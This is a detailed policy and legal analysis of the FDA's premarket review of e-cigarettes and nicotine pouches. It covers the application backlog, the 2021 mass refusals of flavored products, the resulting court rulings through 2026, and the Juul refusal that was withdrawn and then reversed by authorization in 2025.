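In *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them*, Burr (2026) notes that the FDA has collected more than $10 billion in these fees and authorized very few smoke-free products. Richard Burr is a former senator from North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state, and chairs a trade group that wants faster approvals. The fees were collected over 17 years and also pay for inspections, research and public education, so the total does not show that the review staff had plenty of money. However,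 older evidence suggests that money was not always the problem. GAO found that by the end of September 2012 the center had spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected, partly because it was slow to award contracts.

Hiring was difficult too. In 2023 the health department's inspector general recommended that the center seek direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some federal hiring steps. The inspector general marked that recommendation as implemented in April 2024. A year later the department laid off thousands of FDA employees and removed the head of the tobacco center, Brian King. The backlog still fell sharply in 2025, mainly through refusals, which need far less expert time than authorizations.

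The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, put more of the blame on management. Its panel reviewed the center in 2022 and urged it to develop “a more clear and predictable framework” for applications and to spell out what it expected from companies, ABC 17 News reported. The panel concluded that the agency had “struggled to function as a regulator”, partly because of its own policy choices. These included the scope of its review regulations, which both companies and FDA staff found hard to apply.

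### Triage, guidance and the pouch pilot

The FDA began by deciding which applications to read first. By mid-January 2021, it had taken preliminary steps on about 29,000 products, 0.6 percent of those it then knew about. In June, acting commissioner Janet Woodcock said the agency would prioritize products with the largest market share, according to GovCIO Media's *FDA Responds to Tobacco Application Spikes*. This was a sensible way to reach the products most people were using, but it gave small companies' applications the lowest priority. That August, the FDA began refusing their flavored products in bulk.

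The agency also published several guidance documents after finding that poor applications were slowing its reviewers. Much of this advice, like the 2021 rule, came too late for companies that had applied by the September 2020 deadline.

In September 2025 the FDA started a pilot program for nicotine pouches, promising applicants more frequent feedback and quicker decisions. That December it authorized the six on! PLUS pouches and announced that it had finished the review "in record time". The decision came 361 days after Helix had resubmitted them, twice the legal limit. The pilot also included the strongest version of the pouch, and in September 2026 Helix was still waiting for a decision on it.

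The FDA said in May 2026 that it would add no more products to the pilot. It plans to apply what it learned to other types of product, though GAO thought it was too early to know whether reviews would get faster. E-cigarette reviews will probably be harder to speed up, because nicotine pouches have no battery, heating coil or aerosol, which lets reviewers skip much of the engineering and some of the toxicology.

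R Street Institute's *From Queue to Quality* proposes using AI to modernize the reviews. Software could catch an outdated form in less than 179 days, but it would help less with deciding whether a product's benefit to smokers outweighs its risk to young people, because that depends on a judgment the FDA has not written down.

### The Texas lawsuit and the plan for a new rule

On 2 September 2026, two Texas retailers, a trade association, and the Altria subsidiaries Helix and NJOY sued the FDA in federal court in Lubbock. They argue that the 2021 rule breaks the law by letting the agency decide when the 180 days begin, and that the FDA adopted the rule without explaining how it could ever meet the deadline. Law360 reported that the vape and pouch subsidiaries of R.J. Reynolds have asked to join the case.

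The companies have a good argument about the word "receipt". If the FDA forbids applicants to send samples and then refuses to start the review period because it has none, it is extending its own deadline. The companies overstate their case by writing that the Act does not mention samples, because elsewhere in the complaint they list samples among the things the Act says an application must contain. The FDA can reasonably answer that an application without samples is incomplete, but it will find it harder to explain why companies may not send them at the start.

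It is less clear that the rule caused the delays. Helix's oldest pending applications, for 45 pouches, date from May 2020, and the FDA had missed the deadline on them almost a year before it published the rule. According to the companies, the agency has never met the deadline, and in 2011 it was already unable to review about 3,600 substantial equivalence reports on time. The companies also describe the current backlog as "millions" of applications in one passage and calculate it as 130,900 in another, but only the lower figure fits GAO's count.

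The companies want the court to strike down the rule and order the FDA to design a faster process. They also want an injunction that would stop the agency from enforcing the approval requirement against any of their products whose applications have been pending for more than 180 days. Helix and NJOY could then sell a product without approval once the FDA missed its deadline. That would give the FDA a strong reason to hurry, but also a reason to refuse any application its reviewers could not finish in time. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida was sympathetic to another challenge to the rule, concluding that pouch sales during the case would not significantly harm the public interest.

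The FDA announced on 28 September that it might replace the rule, and its announcement referred to the Texas lawsuit. It promised to seek public input on any change and to keep reviewing applications in the meantime. Officials want to make it easier for flavored vapes and other products to enter the market legally, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Reason. A new rule is unlikely to come soon, since the present one took two years from proposal to publication. In early December Burr, whose trade group had welcomed the announcement, was still accusing the agency of stalling.

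### Too few staff, poor applications or too demanding a test

The FDA could not have reviewed every application it received in 2020, however many staff it could realistically have hired. Deciding eight million applications in 180 days would have meant deciding more than 44,000 a day. There were so many because filing was free, one deadline covered the whole market, and each bottle size counted as a separate product. The same conditions largely caused the poor applications, because a company with thousands of liquids and a few months to apply was not going to run a study on each.

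This explanation does not fit the products that the FDA eventually authorized. Their makers had submitted enough evidence to satisfy the FDA, yet the first 15 products still spent well over a year in scientific review. Helix and NJOY blame the amount of information the rule requires. Their own applications ran to thousands of pages. During the rulemaking, one e-cigarette company counted nearly 100 requirements and said this was significantly more than for a prescription drug or medical device. The companies suggested that the FDA accept summaries of published research and limited testing for smoke-free products. The FDA replied that this would leave it with too little information to make the decision the Act requires.

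The agency is right that summaries of published research could not show what a particular device emits. But it could reduce repetition, for example by letting a company test one base liquid thoroughly and then submit only the differences for each flavor or strength. The pouch pilot suggests that better procedure can speed up reviews without changing the rule or the public-health standard. It produced the FDA's fastest PMTA decisions, apparently through closer contact with applicants, but it does not show whether the agency's present staff could give every applicant that much attention.

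Either more reviewers or a shorter list of requirements would probably help with the serious applications that remain. Nobody can say which would help more, because the FDA does not record how long each step of its scientific review takes.

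## Refusing applications in bulk and defending the refusals in court

The FDA checked most of the applications that reached scientific review for one kind of evidence and refused every flavored product that lacked it. The refusals led to five years of lawsuits. Companies argued that the FDA had told them long-term studies would probably not be needed. They also argued that a requirement imposed on a whole industry amounted to a general rule, which the agency should have published in draft first.

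### The denials of August and September 2021

On 26 August 2021 the FDA announced it had refused about 55,000 flavored products at once. The announcement was the first time it had said flavored products needed long-term studies, according to the Fifth Circuit's *SWT Global Supply, Incorporated v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024). In September it refused the flavored liquids of five companies from Texas and Mississippi, using the same standard wording it sent to thousands of other makers. In all of 2021 it refused more than a million applications, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

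The FDA told each company that its application did not meet the comparative-efficacy standard because it had no randomized trial, long-term cohort study or equally reliable evidence comparing the product with a tobacco-flavored one.

One of these refusals went to Drip More, which makes liquids under the Candy King brand in flavors such as Strawberry Bubblegum and Peachy Rings. On 9 September 2020, the last permitted day, it applied to sell 64 products, and the FDA refused them all on 14 October 2021. In *Drip More LLC v. FDA*, a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, Judge Robert Huie (2026) describes the review that came with the refusal.

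Most of the evidence in that review concerned flavored e-cigarettes in general. In 2020, 84.7 percent of high school students who vaped used a flavored product. Among young users, 93.2 percent had started with a flavored product, compared with 52.9 percent of users aged 25 and over. The FDA did look at Drip More's customer survey, but found that it did not cover the products in the application, follow people over time or compare flavors.

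### The "fatal flaw" memo and the unread marketing plans

FDA officials set out the procedure in an internal memo on 9 July 2021, seven weeks before the first mass denial. An application for a flavored product had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized trial nor a long-term cohort study. Reviewers recorded the result on a checkbox form. The FDA later withdrew the memo, but companies maintained that reviewers kept following it.

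The evidence is mixed on whether the FDA used a checklist to refuse applications. The near-identical letters suggest that it did, and the form recorded only whether an application contained one of the two kinds of study. But the letters allowed for other evidence, and someone read Drip More's survey closely enough to list its faults.

The FDA admitted that "for the sake of efficiency" it had not read the marketing plans, in which companies explained how they would keep their products away from young people. It said that no plan it had seen so far had reduced the risk enough, and that it knew of no sales restriction that had kept young people from getting e-cigarettes.

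Leaving the marketing plans unread saved time but did not fit the public-health standard, since a plan that nearly eliminated use by young people would reduce the benefit a product had to show. The FDA conceded that this was "theoretically possible", and in 2026 it authorized Glas's fruit pods largely because of their age lock. Without opening the plans, it could not have known whether an applicant had proposed something similar in 2020. Most plans probably did not include such a measure, since they relied on age checks in shops and careful advertising. When the FDA later refused VDX Distro's menthol liquids, it told the company that it now reviews every marketing plan because of concerns raised by some courts.

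### What the FDA had told applicants

Before the deadline, the FDA issued guidance suggesting that applicants would probably not need new long-term studies. The five companies in the *SWT* case relied on this guidance. They submitted customer surveys, marketing plans and plans for preventing sales to minors, and promised to sell only through age-restricted shops and websites. The FDA then refused their products for lack of such studies, a change the companies called a “surprise switcheroo”.

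The FDA replied that it had never promised to authorize an application without such studies. It had worded its guidance conditionally and had recommended that applicants compare their products' health risks with those of other products on the market. The Tobacco Control Act also calls for research on whether a product is less risky than “other tobacco products”.

A careful reader of the guidance would have known that a survey of satisfied customers might not be enough. But few would have guessed that a mango liquid had to outperform a tobacco-flavored one, because the obvious comparison was with a cigarette. The FDA did not tell companies that the comparison with a tobacco-flavored liquid was missing until it refused their applications, when it was too late to add it. They could apply again, but could not lawfully sell the product in the meantime.

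### Wages and White Lion in the lower courts

A company whose application the FDA has refused can ask a federal appeals court to set the refusal aside. The court applies the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. It asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily and whether it followed the required procedure. These are the main rulings on flavored e-cigarettes:

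| Court and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, full court, early 2024 | Did the FDA unlawfully change what it asked for? | Yes |
| Supreme Court, 2 April 2025 | The same question | No |
| Supreme Court, 20 June 2025 | May retailers challenge a refusal? | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit, 24 June 2026 | Is the flavor comparison a "tobacco product standard"? | No |
| Ninth Circuit, 10 August 2026 | Did the FDA have to make the comparison by rulemaking? | No |
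| Fifth Circuit, 19 August 2026 | The same question, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Yes |

Wages and White Lion Investments, a maker of flavored liquids, brought the case that reached the Supreme Court first. In 2021 one panel of Fifth Circuit judges suspended the refusal while the case went on, but in 2022 another ruled for the FDA, according to Wikipedia's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C*. All the court's active judges then reheard the case together, and in early 2024 they set the refusals aside.

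The majority found that the FDA had not given fair notice that it would require long-term studies, had not acknowledged changing its position, and had ignored the money and effort companies had spent relying on its guidance. It also faulted the agency for not reading the marketing plans. Six months later, the same court applied this ruling to the five companies in *SWT*.

Elsewhere the FDA mostly won. Appeals courts in Washington, Philadelphia, Chicago and several other cities held that it could require a comparison between flavors. Most also held that the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans made no difference, because the plans proposed only measures the agency had already found ineffective. The main exception was the Eleventh Circuit, in Atlanta, which ruled for the e-cigarette maker Bidi Vapor in 2022. It held that the FDA should have considered Bidi's plan, which included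 technology for tracing products and detecting counterfeits.

A company's chances therefore depended heavily on where it sued. Lawyers in a related case told the justices that firms had “flocked” to the Fifth Circuit in search of a friendlier court, Robinson reported for Bloomberg Law in *Justices Side With FDA on E-Cigarettes in New Fifth Circuit Snub*.

### What the Supreme Court decided in April 2025

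The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 2 April 2025 that the Fifth Circuit had been wrong to find the refusals arbitrary. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, reasoned that the Act had always called for comparisons between tobacco products, including among new ones, and that the FDA's guidance did not contradict the comparison it later demanded. He added that the agency did not have to issue guidance at all, and that it could work out the Act's meaning as it evaluated applications, even if its guidance had not perfectly predicted the final test.

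Alito also rejected the claim that the FDA had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" memo. Courts presume that officials act properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and he concluded from the record that the agency had never enforced the memo rigidly.

Companies that bottle liquid for refillable tanks also complained that the FDA's 2020 enforcement priorities had concentrated on flavored cartridges, which seemed to imply that the agency was less worried about their products. Alito answered that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a “serious reliance interest” (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025). The point applies to any company that builds a business on an agency's tolerance of an illegal product.

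The justices did not approve of the FDA's handling of marketing plans. The agency had not contested the finding that it changed its position on them, and argued only that the error was harmless. A court normally upholds an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, but it can overlook an error that clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. The Fifth Circuit had used the wrong version of this test, so the Supreme Court sent the question back, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*.

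The FDA's best argument on that question was that it had read very similar plans from other companies and refused their products anyway. The justices left this for the lower court to decide, according to *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), an account by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting the companies. On 21 April the Supreme Court also vacated the *SWT* ruling and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it, as the docket in *No. 24-474* shows.

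The FDA's unanimous victory settled that it could demand the comparison, but Alito expressly left open whether the agency should have adopted that demand through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The Court had not agreed to hear that question, although the companies had raised it in their brief.

### Retailers' right to sue and the choice of court

Under the Tobacco Control Act, anyone "adversely affected" by a refusal can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington or in the one for the region where they live or have their main place of business. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Company is based in North Carolina, where the regional appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had already upheld the FDA's approach. The company instead sued in the Fifth Circuit, together with retailers from that region. The FDA objected that only the company that had applied could sue.

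On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that retailers could also sue over the FDA's refusals. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Tobacco Product Retailers Can Challenge FDA Marketing Denial* (2025), Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that when the FDA refuses a product, a shop either loses the profit from selling it or risks imprisonment by selling it anyway.

The justices did not decide whether every company in a joint lawsuit must have its own connection to the region. The Fifth Circuit has since held that one local company is enough, in a case that NicQuid, an e-liquid maker from outside the region, brought there with Wood Creek Vapory, a Texas company.

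Pierce (2025), in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds*, calls the Supreme Court's ruling a major victory for “corporate forum shopping”, the practice of picking the court most likely to rule in one's favor. The criticism is hard to answer in practice, since almost any e-cigarette maker can find a shop in Texas that wants to sell its products. But Barrett's opinion is a straightforward reading of the statute. A shop that cannot sell a product is adversely affected, and Congress could have limited lawsuits to applicants.

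### Was the comparison a general rule?

After losing the fair-notice argument, companies turned to the question Alito had left open. They relied on the Tobacco Control Act, which requires public comment on product standards, and on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires it before any agency adopts a substantive rule, meaning one that binds people in general with the force of law.

VDX Distro's lawyers argued only under the Tobacco Control Act and lost in the Fifth Circuit on 24 June 2026. Judge Cory Wilson called the FDA's comparison “a balancing test, not a ban”. But he acknowledged that the FDA applied it to every flavored product, and wrote that such uniformity “may be tantamount” to applying a rule. He left that question for another case because VDX had not raised it.

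FDA Law Blog reports that the FDA wrote to the judges on 14 May 2026, presenting its authorization of Glas's pods that month as proof that it weighed each product individually. VDX replied that Glas had simply passed the "check-the-box fatal flaw review" because it had submitted a comparative study. VDX did not explain in its reply why the fruit pods succeeded when that study found no significant advantage over tobacco flavor.

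The Ninth Circuit considered both statutes in Drip More's case and ruled for the FDA on 10 August. Huie explained that a rule governs broad classes of people in the future, while an individual decision settles a dispute with a particular party and takes effect at once. The refusal of Drip More's liquids affected only that company. Drip More pointed out that the FDA had refused more than 99 percent of flavored products, but Huie answered that reaching the same result many times does not turn individual decisions into a rule.

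Huie's distinction works well for the refusal letter but is less convincing for the reasoning behind the letter, which the FDA settled in advance and used against thousands of companies.

Drip More also argued that its own products carried little risk, so it should not have to show an extra benefit. It produced records of about 650 online sales in 2018 in which the median buyer was 34, and noted that no underage respondent in four years of national surveys had named its brand. Huie was not persuaded, because sales records would hardly show illegal sales to minors or e-cigarettes passed on by friends, and the survey results might mean only that Drip More was a small brand. He added that the company had not explained why a flavor like Berry Dweebz would appeal to adults but not to children.

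### The NicQuid decision

Nine days later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about rulemaking in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), which combined seven cases. Judge Jerry Smith, who had also sat on the panel that decided VDX's case, held that the flavor comparison was a substantive rule and that the FDA had adopted it without the public comment the Administrative Procedure Act requires. NicQuid had applied in 2020, and the FDA refused its products in May 2024. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the companies dropped their claims about fruit, candy and dessert flavors, which left their claims about menthol, tobacco-flavored and nicotine-free products.

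Smith relied partly on two internal memos from October 2022. The FDA had left them out of its first list of documents for the court and added them later. In one, Brian King, then the head of the tobacco center, concluded that the FDA should apply the same test to menthol as to other flavors. In the other, Benjamin Apelberg described how the center's science office had come to agree. The FDA had earlier told companies that menthol raised "unique considerations" and that it would deal with menthol applications separately.

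Smith gave three reasons for treating the comparison as a rule.

- It applied to an unlimited group: every company that had applied to sell a flavored e-cigarette or might do so in the future.
- It bound the FDA's own staff. Smith did not believe that reviewers were free to authorize a flavored product without the comparison, and he noted that in draft guidance of March 2026 the agency itself had called its approach long-standing and unchanged.
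- The FDA had developed it as a policy for future cases, “behind closed doors”, and not while settling a particular company's application.

The point about staff discretion is strong for 2024, when the FDA refused NicQuid, but weaker after the agency authorized Glas. Smith dismissed that authorization in a footnote as a genuine decision about a single company. But if reviewers could make an exception for Glas, the comparison left them some discretion.

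In VDX's case, the FDA gave a different account of where the menthol policy came from, saying it had worked out the policy while evaluating menthol products from another maker, Logic. If that is true, the policy grew out of a particular application, which is how standards are supposed to develop case by case. Smith's opinion does not discuss this account.

The FDA's main defense was a 1947 Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. Chenery*, which lets agencies choose between making rules and deciding cases. Smith read it more narrowly, noting that under *Chenery* an agency may need to proceed case by case when it could not foresee a problem, has too little experience to write a rule, or faces a problem too varied for any rule to cover. He found that none of these applied, because the FDA had years of data on flavors and young people, had handled millions of applications, and had treated them all alike.

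Smith also argued that even if the FDA could have developed the comparison by deciding cases, it could not have done so through informal decisions like these, which give the applicant no hearing. Rulemaking lets the public comment, and a formal, trial-like hearing lets the affected company argue its case. Smith thought it would make little sense if an agency could avoid both by writing its policy into refusal letters.

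This part of the opinion could apply far beyond tobacco, because Smith lists licensing among the ordinary uses of informal decisions. Read broadly, it would prevent many licensing agencies from developing general standards as they decide applications. It is also in tension with the Supreme Court's 2025 statement that the FDA could work out the meaning of the Act while evaluating applications, since those evaluations were informal too. Smith answers that the justices had declined to rule on rulemaking, which is true but doesn't fully remove the tension.

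Smith's complaint about secrecy is easier to accept. He wrote that makers learned of the requirement only when the FDA refused their products, which was a fair description of 2021. By May 2024 the requirement had been public for almost three years, at least for sweet flavors. But the FDA had told makers of menthol liquids to expect separate treatment, and it recorded its change of mind only in internal memos.

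### Four approvals against 1.2 million refusals

The companies told the court that the FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavored products and authorized four, a success rate of about 0.000333 percent. Smith accepted the figure, doubled it to 0.000666 percent after the Glas decision, and still considered it low enough to suggest "a de facto ban". Eight weeks earlier, Wilson had written for the same court that the comparison did not amount to a ban.

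The count of four covers only NJOY's menthol products. Elsewhere in the opinion, Smith mentions six authorized menthol products, including two from Juul. Adding Glas's four pods makes ten, or about 0.0008 percent, which is still so small a share that the correction hardly matters.

A bigger problem is that a few companies with long product lists could account for much of the 1.2 million refused applications, as they could for the total number of applications. Most of the refused applications also contained no comparative study. Their refusal shows that the FDA enforced the requirement for such a study almost without exception, which supports Smith's view that the requirement was a rule. But it doesn't show that a company with a good study would be refused.

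A better test is how companies fared when they submitted the comparison. Drip More's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that applicants had offered such evidence in ten cases and the FDA had granted all ten. The statement deserves some weight because it came from the FDA's opponent, and Huie cited it as further evidence that the requirement was not a disguised ban. The number matches the ten flavored products from NJOY, Juul and Glas, so the "cases" may be products from only three companies. Two of those ten products, Glas's fruit pods, succeeded without showing a significant advantage.

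Neither ratio shows how many flavored products would have passed if companies had known about the comparison before the deadline. Small shops probably couldn't have paid for the studies even with ample notice. The low approval rate therefore reflects both the cost of the evidence and the lack of warning, and publishing the requirement in draft would have fixed only the second problem.

### Where the two rulings leave the FDA

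The Fifth Circuit canceled the refusals and sent the applications back to the FDA. It told the agency to "rethink the rule", adopt it again after public comment, or take some other lawful course. The companies' products still have no authorization, and an application from 2020 is too old to qualify for protection under the FDA's May 2026 enforcement policy.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting the companies, called the decision “a win for the rule of law” in *Fifth Circuit Rejects FDA’s Regulatory Bait-And-Switch* (2026). Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) assumed that the FDA would appeal to the full Fifth Circuit or the Supreme Court. The Fifth Circuit's disagreement with the Ninth Circuit makes the Supreme Court more likely to take such a case.

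Until a higher court settles the matter, the FDA can apply the comparison to a company that sues in California but not to one that sues in Texas. Because a maker needs only one local retailer to sue in Texas, the stricter ruling could in practice protect companies across the country. The FDA's safest course would be to publish the comparison as a proposed rule while it appeals. It is already considering replacing its rule on what applications must contain, and could seek comment on both together.

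### Announcing the evidence in advance or developing it case by case

An approval agency can decide what evidence to require either before applications arrive or while reviewing them. Announcing the requirements in advance lets companies design the right study, or drop a product that has no chance, before they spend money on an application. It also lets outsiders point out mistakes before the agency has refused thousands of products. But rulemaking takes years, and the agency must commit before it has seen what companies can produce.

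Working case by case is faster than writing a rule and lets the agency learn as it goes. The FDA could change its mind about menthol, and later take account of Glas's lock, without first amending a rule. But the first applicants bear the burden of the agency's learning. That is tolerable when a few companies apply each year, because later applicants can read the early decisions and adjust. In 2020, a single deadline led almost the whole market to apply at once, so no applicant had an earlier decision on a flavored e-cigarette to learn from.

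The FDA could also have announced the comparison in its rule on the contents of applications, which it had been drafting since 2019, but it did not. When it published the final rule in October 2021, it declined to set criteria that every product must meet and promised an “individualized” assessment. The first mass denial had come less than six weeks earlier, and the FDA had already refused tens of thousands of flavored products for lacking the same evidence.

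As an intermediate option, the FDA could have published the comparison as provisional guidance before the deadline, or asked companies for the missing study and given them a fixed time to supply it. Waiting in 2021 would have kept flavored liquids on sale for another year or more while young people were using them. The FDA could have limited that harm by giving extra time only to companies that had already begun a suitable study. It would then have had far fewer applications to reconsider, and a much better answer to the charge that it had changed the requirements after companies applied.

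## The JUUL denial, its withdrawal and the 2025 authorization

Most companies in the mass refusals were small and had sent the FDA little evidence. Juul Labs had laboratories, lawyers and the best-known e-cigarette in the country. In June 2022 the FDA refused its products for a different reason, gaps in the toxicology evidence, and ordered them off the market. The agency suspended that order twelve days later, withdrew it in 2024 and authorized the same products in 2025.

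### The application and the refusal

On 29 July 2020, six weeks before the court's deadline, Juul applied to sell its device and four types of pod, in tobacco and menthol flavors with 3 or 5 percent nicotine. Juul said the application contained more than 110 studies, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA authorizes Juul e-cigarette device and menthol and tobacco pods*. Juul, which had been the dominant US e-cigarette company, predicted that its products would prevent between 875,000 and 1.25 million early deaths by 2100, assuming that they held 35 to 50 percent of the e-cigarette market for decades. The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), which summarizes its eventual decision, reports that FDA scientists found this assumption implausible, noting that Juul's share had fallen from 27.7 percent in 2022 to 17.8 percent in 2024.

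The application passed the acceptance and filing checks in under three weeks. In March 2021 the FDA sent Juul a deficiency letter, and the company replied on 22 June. The agency's chronology lists no further request for data before the FDA denied all five products on 23 June 2022.

The refusal of 23 June 2022 required Juul to stop selling the products and remove those already on the market. The FDA said the applications “lacked sufficient evidence regarding the toxicological profile of the products”, as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2022). Some of Juul's studies gave insufficient or conflicting results on genotoxicity (damage to genetic material that can lead to cancer). The agency was also concerned that harmful chemicals might be leaching from the pods into the liquid. The FDA said these gaps had kept it from completing its toxicological review, but that it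 had received no clinical information suggesting an immediate hazard.

These statements are consistent, because the law requires the maker to supply the evidence. But Juul's products had been on sale since 2015 and the FDA had seen no signs of an immediate hazard, so it could have given the company a few more months to fill the gaps in its evidence.

### Juul's challenge

After the FDA declined to put the order on hold, Juul went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The company called the order “extraordinary and unlawful” and said the order would stop nearly all its business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Juul Wins Emergency Order Blocking FDA Ban From US Market* (2022). On 24 June, one day after the FDA's refusal, three judges suspended the order in the D.C. Circuit's *Juul Labs, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2022). This was an administrative stay, which gives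 judges time to consider a motion and does not indicate which side is right.

Juul argued that the FDA had overlooked data the company had already supplied. The agency had faulted Juul for not measuring the toxic effects of four chemicals in the aerosol. Juul replied that its 6,000 pages of aerosol data showed that the chemicals “are not observable in the aerosol that Juul users inhale”, CSP Daily News reported. It also pointed out that the FDA had acknowledged in its order that people who used only Juul were exposed to far fewer carcinogens than smokers. In its motion of 27 June, the company blamed political pressure and said that the FDA had treated other makers more leniently, Mealey's reported in *Juul Blasts FDA’s PMTA Process In New Motion To Stay Ban* (2022).

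The FDA's response was due on 7 July, according to Convenience Store News. On 5 July the agency suspended its own order, saying that some scientific issues needed more review. The court then put the case on hold at both sides' request, so no judge ever decided whether the FDA had overlooked the data. The quick suspension suggests that Juul's argument had at least some merit. Outsiders cannot check how much, because Juul filed parts of the argument under seal and the FDA blacked out the names of key chemicals in its later summary.

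### The second review

The further review took 23 months. On 6 June 2024 the FDA withdrew the refusal, citing new court decisions about other companies' products and its review of information from Juul. The FDA (2024) stressed that the withdrawal was neither an authorization nor a sign that one would follow, and that the products still could not lawfully be sold. On the same day it sent Juul a second deficiency letter. The agency answered the company's questions about the letter in July, and Juul submitted its response on 30 August, 85 days after the letter was sent.

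By then the FDA had changed how it assessed toxicity. Juul had originally tested whether its whole liquids and aerosols caused genetic damage. Both 5 percent liquids gave positive results in laboratory tests, as did the aerosol from the 3 percent tobacco pod. Another laboratory test was inconclusive because Juul had used ethanol as a solvent, which can disable the enzymes the test needs. In the animal studies, nicotine's toxicity probably kept the doses too low to reveal any genetic damage. Juul repeated the laboratory tests with other solvents in 2024, and the results were negative.

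The new results mattered less than Juul might have hoped, because the FDA had decided that tests on a whole mixture say little about cancer risk. In memos signed on 3 and 4 June 2024, just before it withdrew the refusal, the agency described its newer approach. Scientists identify each chemical that might cause cancer, estimate the added risk from a lifetime of exposure, and add up the results. These were its estimates for Juul:

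| Pod | Extra cancers per 100,000 lifetime users | Share of a reference cigarette's risk | Compared with the median authorized e-cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 3% | 411 | 2.1% | 55% higher |
| Tobacco, 5% | 373 | 1.9% | 41% higher |
| Menthol, 3% | 159–338 | 0.8–1.7% | 40% lower to 28% higher |
| Menthol, 5% | 165–368 | 0.8–1.8% | 38% lower to 39% higher |

The menthol figures are ranges because scientists knew too little about some of the ingredients. The estimated cancer risk is much lower for a smoker who switches completely to Juul, but may be higher for someone who switches to a Juul tobacco pod from another authorized e-cigarette. The FDA judged that the benefit to smokers outweighed this possible increase.

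The FDA had refused Juul's pods in 2022 partly over leaching, and it had not fully settled a similar question when it authorized them in 2025. Two chemicals had passed into the liquid as it aged, and Juul submitted tests suggesting that less than 3 percent of them reached the aerosol. FDA chemists rejected the method, so the toxicologists assumed that users inhaled all of both chemicals. At that level, exposure exceeded several safety thresholds used for poorly studied substances. The toxicologists found no studies suggesting that the two chemicals were harmful and none showing that they were safe. They still concluded that the overall risk of diseases other than cancer was probably lower than from cigarettes.

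### The authorization of July 2025

On 17 July 2025 the FDA authorized the device and all four pods. Juul's main evidence that they helped smokers came from adults who had just bought a Juul for the first time. Researchers asked them about smoking and vaping at intervals for two years. The FDA estimated that 38.4 to 46.6 percent of smokers who used the tobacco pod switched completely, compared with 44.1 to 51.9 percent of those who used menthol. The ranges reflect different ways of accounting for people who dropped out of the study.

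The agency compared these rates with the 5 to 6 percent of smokers who quit without help and the 8 to 9 percent who quit with nicotine patches or similar products. The comparison favors Juul, because people who buy an e-cigarette are probably more motivated to switch than the average smoker. Juul also ran an online randomized trial, in which 17.9 percent of smokers given the tobacco pod said after a year that they had not smoked in the past 30 days. The FDA's summary gives no quit rate for the trial's comparison group, which received printed advice. The evidence supports a benefit of uncertain size.

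Juul also had to meet the comparative-efficacy standard for its menthol pods. After adjusting for differences between users, the FDA found that people who used menthol pods were 11 to 15 percent more likely to switch from cigarettes than people who used tobacco-flavored pods, and it called the added benefit moderate. The participants had chosen their own flavors, which weakens the comparison. The advantage was clearest among people who smoked non-menthol cigarettes, who were 22 to 28 percent more likely to switch with menthol pods. The FDA concluded that the study did not show any extra benefit for menthol smokers, even though menthol pods might seem the natural substitute for them.

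The risk to young people was smaller than it had been at Juul's peak. Of the middle and high school students who vaped in 2024, 12.6 percent had used a Juul product in the previous 30 days and 3.2 percent named it as their usual brand. But in Juul's own survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, about half of those who had never used its products were curious about them, and a third had some intention of trying them. The FDA expected that non-smokers who started would eventually absorb as much nicotine as smokers do and progress to regular use. It acknowledged that teenagers might return to menthol pods if other products became harder to get.

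Juul had not proposed a lock on the device, so the FDA relied on marketing restrictions. In its order letter, the agency told Juul that it could not have authorized the products without them. FDA staff had noticed that Juul might later advertise through channels that its plan excluded, such as broadcast television and radio, so they recommended restrictions and reporting requirements. They also recommended that the FDA keep monitoring reports of seizures, fires and lung injuries.

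### The cost of three uncertain years

Juul nearly filed for bankruptcy after the refusal, according to Reuters' *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes* (2025). It cut hundreds of jobs and paid billions of dollars to settle lawsuits over its part in the rise of teenage vaping, according to PBS's *Juul can continue selling e-cigarettes as FDA says vaping benefits outweigh risks*. The settlements concerned earlier conduct, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the refusal caused.

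The refusal was in force for about a day, and the device and the four pods stayed on sale the whole time. For the next three years their sale was illegal, but the FDA chose to tolerate it. That left users exposed for three more years if the toxicological concerns were serious, and if they were minor, the refusal had nearly destroyed a company for little reason.

### Correction, politics or reward

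The FDA presents the authorization as the result of an extensive scientific review and credits new information that Juul sent after the second deficiency letter. Juul did supply new tests and a fuller list of hazardous ingredients, which partly supports this account. But the FDA reopened the review only after Juul had gone to court, and it acknowledges in a footnote that its views on toxicology had “evolved” since 2022. Better data from Juul and a change in the agency's method both contributed to the new outcome.

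Juul's claim of political pressure has some basis. In April 2021, ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, and other health groups urged the FDA to refuse Juul's products, and in April 2022 they urged it to refuse menthol e-cigarettes. Juul said members of Congress had pressed the agency to promise never to authorize the company's products. However, FDA specialists in chemistry, toxicology and other fields had completed their second-round reviews in mid-June 2022, about a week before the refusal, and the laboratory results were inconclusive. Pressure might explain why the FDA refused the application instead of asking for more data, but no public document shows that pressure was the reason.

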